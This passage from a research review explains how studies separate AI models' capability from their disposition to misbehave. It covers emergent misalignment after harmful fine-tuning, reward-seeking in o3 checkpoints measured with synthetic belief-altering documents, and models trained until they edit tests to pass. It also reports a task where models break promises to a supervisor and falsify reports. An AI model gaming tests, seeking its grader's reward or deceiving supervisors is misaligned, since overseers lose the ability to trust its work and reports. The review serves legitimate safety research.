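Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a language model rate each item's band in advance using rubrics, so they need to estimate only one trait value per AI model from its responses. A model's estimate then doesn't depend on which other models are in the panel. But any mistake in the ratings carries over into the estimate, and is hard to detect with a small panel.

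### The theory behind the formula

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation score presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable. Averaging scores treats all questions as equally informative. An item response model treats the answers as the product of a hidden trait. Other models divide capability into separate skills, and researchers who use them must decide whether a question requires all of those skills or any one of them.

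One study tested seven small open-weight models on eight language tasks and analyzed the responses in four ways. Averages and item response models generally ranked the AI models similarly, but one model with the same accuracy on two tasks got a higher ability estimate for the task with harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning differed more between analyses. In one, poor results on a movie recommendation task were attributed to weak social reasoning. Another accounted for a lack of world knowledge and produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

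Attributing a model's conduct to skill or disposition involves the same kind of choice. Jo and Wilson advise researchers to repeat an evaluation under other plausible theories and report where the conclusions differ. Suppose a strong agent with an ability of 4 and a weaker one with an ability of 1 both misbehave in 27 percent of runs. Under the additive formula used for Able and Willing, the strong agent's disposition is −2 and the weaker one's is 1. Under the multiplicative formula, they are about 0.1 and 1.2. The weaker agent is more inclined to misbehave under both formulas, but the gap is 3 points under the additive formula and about 1 under the multiplicative one.

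## Experiments that change capability or disposition separately

Regression, matching and latent-variable methods all analyze finished models, whose training somebody else chose. An experimenter can instead train several copies of one model differently and measure both capability and misbehavior in each. The copies share a developer, release date and earlier training, so any difference between them must come from the new training or chance.

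The experimenter still doesn't set capability directly. Training changes it along with other properties, so capability can be a mediator here too. For comparison, the experimenter can train another copy of the model in a way that affects capability similarly but leaves out the content suspected of changing the disposition.

### Capability checks after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When those examples are narrowly harmful, such as bad medical advice, the model can start to misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen such datasets and tested the 104 resulting models on up to 3,202 questions about eight behaviors. The study excluded questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical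 advice will give more of it.

The study also tested each fine-tuned model's capability on 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 instruction-following tasks from IFEval. Its five-point warning threshold applies to the average change across the three tests, and only if misbehavior also rises.

The threshold is reasonable given the size of the tests. For a model that scores about 80 percent on each test, the average change has a standard error of at most about 2 points, so a 5-point loss is unlikely to be chance. The study also excludes any capability test on the same subject as the training data. Training on wrong mathematics lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points, which mostly shows that the models learned the errors in the data.

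Two of the eight models lost more than 5 points on average across the datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misbehavior, 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the highest possible rate. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its misbehavior rose by only 0.217, less than in two models that kept nearly all their ability. Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's result, but the flag doesn't measure how much.

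The study's matched controls are better evidence. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of harmful ones, which should reduce ability by about the same amount. The table shows the average rise in the four behaviors that lost ability is most likely to affect.

| Behavior | Trained on harmful answers | Trained on good answers |
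|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Across the four behaviors, misbehavior rose by an average of 0.261 in the models trained on harmful answers and fell by 0.023 in the controls, which were trained on good answers. The models trained on harmful answers also lost 1.4 points of capability, while the controls gained 0.1. But for this 1.5-point difference to explain the 0.28 gap in misbehavior, each lost point would have to add about 0.19. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, so its misbehavior would have risen by 1.1, which is more than the maximum possible. It actually rose by 0.27.

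Chance differences between training runs may contribute to the results, because the researchers trained each model only once per dataset and the paper is inconsistent about whether each pair used the same random seed. Ministral's score also rose by 0.275 after training on secure code, one of the control datasets, while no other control run raised a score by more than 0.090. Secure code was the only control that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, so fine-tuning on any code may partly explain Ministral's results.

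A result of no change needs checking too. Qwen3.8-27B's misbehavior rose by just 0.001, but the training may have had little effect on the model. Even after training on hallucinated answers, it did not hallucinate more, while Ministral's score for the same behavior rose by 0.995, though this check used only 23 questions. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, may have limited effect on Qwen's unusual architecture. If so, the result is weak evidence that the model is disposed to resist emergent misalignment.

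### Incoherent answers that count as unsafe

Fine-tuning can improve one ability and damage another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets. They used four training settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, producing 400 versions. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts.

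They argue that earlier studies of fine-tuning and safety chose their training settings arbitrarily. They say researchers should measure the safety of the version that does the intended task best, because that is the one a user would pick. The table shows results for the most accurate version on some of the tasks. The harm rate is the share of responses that Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, judged unsafe.

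| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, ARC | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 8B, ARC | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 4B, yes/no reading questions | 87.2% | 90.1% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |

The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and the fine-tuned models began to answer other prompts with single letters too, including requests for harmful information. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, which made the two ARC results look alarming. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these classifications reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety.

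A capability score based on ARC would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on ARC rose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model (in this case GPT-2). Unusually high perplexity is a sign that the answers may be incoherent.

Another option is to discard incoherent answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does. This leaves fewer answers to compare, and they may be unrepresentative. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. The paper's results stayed in the same order when the analysis was repeated using only items with a score both before and after fine-tuning.

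Measuring capability alongside safety also helps when comparing safety methods. SafeLoRA adjusts fine-tuned weights to preserve the original model's safety training. For Llama 8B on GSM8K, the SafeLoRA version with the lowest harm rate (2.5 percent) reached 49.7 percent accuracy, losing about five-sixths of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The most accurate version kept nearly all of the gain, with 67.8 percent accuracy and a harm rate of 3.2 percent. Comparing harm rates alone would favor the first version, even though it had barely learned the task.

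The study covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its main capability measure is accuracy on the fine-tuning task, not general capability. Its conclusions also depend on the safety test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

### Four stages of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints from one run have the same developer, data and starting model, so comparing them shows what further training changed.

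*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied reward-seeking in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. This disposition is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

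To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. They wrote a second set with the two preferences swapped.
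3. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how much their behavior differed.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. The researchers put the information in training data because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They used opposing preferences because an earlier version of the method, which described one authority at a time, gave misleading results. A model that learned that the grader liked some style could conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

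The most striking results come from a task where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grows in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report.

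On questions of coding style, Højmark and colleagues paired four authorities in every combination: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others, while the gaps among the other three changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

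The later checkpoints also had more training in solving problems, so they might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and had more chances to recall them. The pairs without the grader are partial evidence against this, because better learning should widen those gaps too. But if a checkpoint had no preference between, say, users and European law, learning the documents better would leave that gap at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations, along with several others, and concluded that none adequately explains the trend.

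They also studied models whose disposition Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately changed. Redwood had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating, which suggests that the training taught a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. However, the experiment didn't include a copy trained equally long on tests that it couldn't edit, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general.

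### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its successful attempts. That includes habits that had nothing to do with the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, can predict how a model's internal features change during this training. The equation is

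change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄.

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives to the attempt, w̄ is the average weight and Δz is the change in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if it tends to occur in well-rewarded attempts. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself.

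Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of attempts. Attempts with this trait earn the reward 60 percent of the time, and the others earn it 50 percent of the time. In a simplified version of training, each attempt's weight equals its reward, and the trait passes unchanged from one round to the next. The average weight is 0.51, and the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009. The share of attempts with the trait therefore rises by 0.009 ÷ 0.51, or 1.8 percentage points, in the first round. If the success rates stay the same, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 20 rounds 81 percent of attempts have it.

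The covariance would be the same whether thinking about the grader earned the extra reward itself or merely tended to accompany careful checking, a useful skill that earned the reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a model on GSM8K and tracked three internal features: one that initially correlated positively with reward, one that correlated negatively and one that was neutral. The initial correlation was associated with the direction each feature changed, but the size and course of the change varied. The features leveled off early while the model's accuracy kept improving, so part of the capability gain came without a matching change in these traits. However, measuring three features during training on math problems is very different from measuring deception by agents.

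*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common.

Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model has a narrow trick for each kind of task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, and that the habit starts out 1,000 times weaker than each trick. Each training step strengthens both the habit and the trick for that kind of task by 5 percent. After 200 steps on one kind of task, the trick is still 1,000 times stronger than the habit. If the 200 steps are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, each trick is strengthened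 only 10 times, while the habit is strengthened 200 times and ends up about 11 times stronger than any trick. In the toy model too, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at first.

### Did capability cause the trait?

Two explanations fit the o3 results. Reinforcement learning may have made the model more capable, and a more capable model may be better at working out what its grader rewards. Or the training may have raised capability and reward-seeking separately. Both explanations predict that later checkpoints will be more capable and more reward-seeking, so adding checkpoints from the same run wouldn't help distinguish them.

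Training several copies of one checkpoint in different ways could distinguish the explanations. The invented figures below show the gap in favor of the grader, in percentage points, that each explanation predicts.

| Training given to the copy | Capability score | Gap if capability is the cause | Gap if reward training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 60 | 40 | 16 |
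| Reward training that adds no skill | 50 | 16 | 40 |
| Ordinary reward training | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The second and third copies are the informative ones, but both are hard to make. A copy trained on correct solutions could learn to reason about graders by imitation if the solutions came from a model that does so. Reward training that adds no skill can't just reward correct answers on tasks the model has mastered. If every attempt earns the same reward, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, and no behavior is selected over another. The reward would have to vary for some reason other than skill, such as whether the code follows an arbitrary style rule that the model has to infer from hints about the grader.

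Capability and disposition may also both matter. Højmark and colleagues expect models that know more about their own situation to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. In that case the fourth copy would show a larger gap than the second and third would lead us to expect, and no single figure would give the share of the effect due to capability.

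### Changing reasoning effort with the weights fixed

Users can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Varying one model's reasoning effort changes its performance without changing its weights. The developer, release date, training data and safety training also stay the same, which no comparison between models can achieve.

Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 20 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and succeeds in 30 percent of those attempts, for a misbehavior rate of 6 percent. At high effort, it succeeds in 60 percent of attempts. If it still attempts sabotage in 20 percent of runs, the misbehavior rate doubles to 12 percent, entirely because of greater skill. If it instead attempts sabotage in 35 percent of runs, the rate rises to 21 percent. Greater skill then accounts for 6 percentage points of the increase and the additional attempts for the other 9, so longer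 reasoning also made the model more likely to attempt sabotage.

Such a test isolates the effect of additional reasoning on one model. The extra reasoning may improve skill, but it also gives the model more time to notice that it is being tested, to recall its developer's rules or to find a justification for breaking them. It can also make errors less consistent, as it did for the Qwen3 models on exam questions, so each effort level needs repeated runs. It can't give the model knowledge it never learned, so the result may differ from that of a more capable model trained on more data.

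Varying reasoning effort could also test one of the rival explanations for the o3 results. If later checkpoints follow the grader more only because they reason for longer, limiting every checkpoint to the same reasoning length should remove most of the trend. The limit might still affect the checkpoints unequally, because a model trained to reason at length may do badly when cut short.

The fine-tuning results apply to models that answer without extended reasoning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* turned off the reasoning mode of the four models that had one, so that all eight would work the same way. Its ranking of the models might change with reasoning switched on.

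### From one training run to other developers

The o3 result is good evidence that this training run increased reward-seeking. But it comes from a single run of one model family, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released models have, so it does not show that OpenAI's products are more reward-seeking than another company's.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt to repeat the study on another developer's model, found no such effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make the method work reliably. They warn that finding no effect on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents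 didn't work.

The same training can also affect models differently. Redwood's training increased the grader's advantage by 53 points in gpt-oss-120b and by 13 in Kimi K2.5. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, identical fine-tuning settings raised misbehavior by 0.001 to 0.565. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of capability or training in one model and subtract it from the misbehavior gap between two others.

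Differences in the starting model could produce this variation. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies that possibility with a simple mathematical model. In its Price equation example, a model that starts out thinking about its grader in 10 percent of attempts does so in 81 percent after 20 rounds of training, while a model that starts at 0.1 percent reaches only about 4 percent after the same training. Comparing only the finished models would suggest that their developers had trained them very differently.

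To find out what caused such a gap, researchers could apply each developer's reinforcement learning to each developer's starting model. For two developers, this takes four training runs and access to both companies' starting models and training methods, which outside researchers rarely have.
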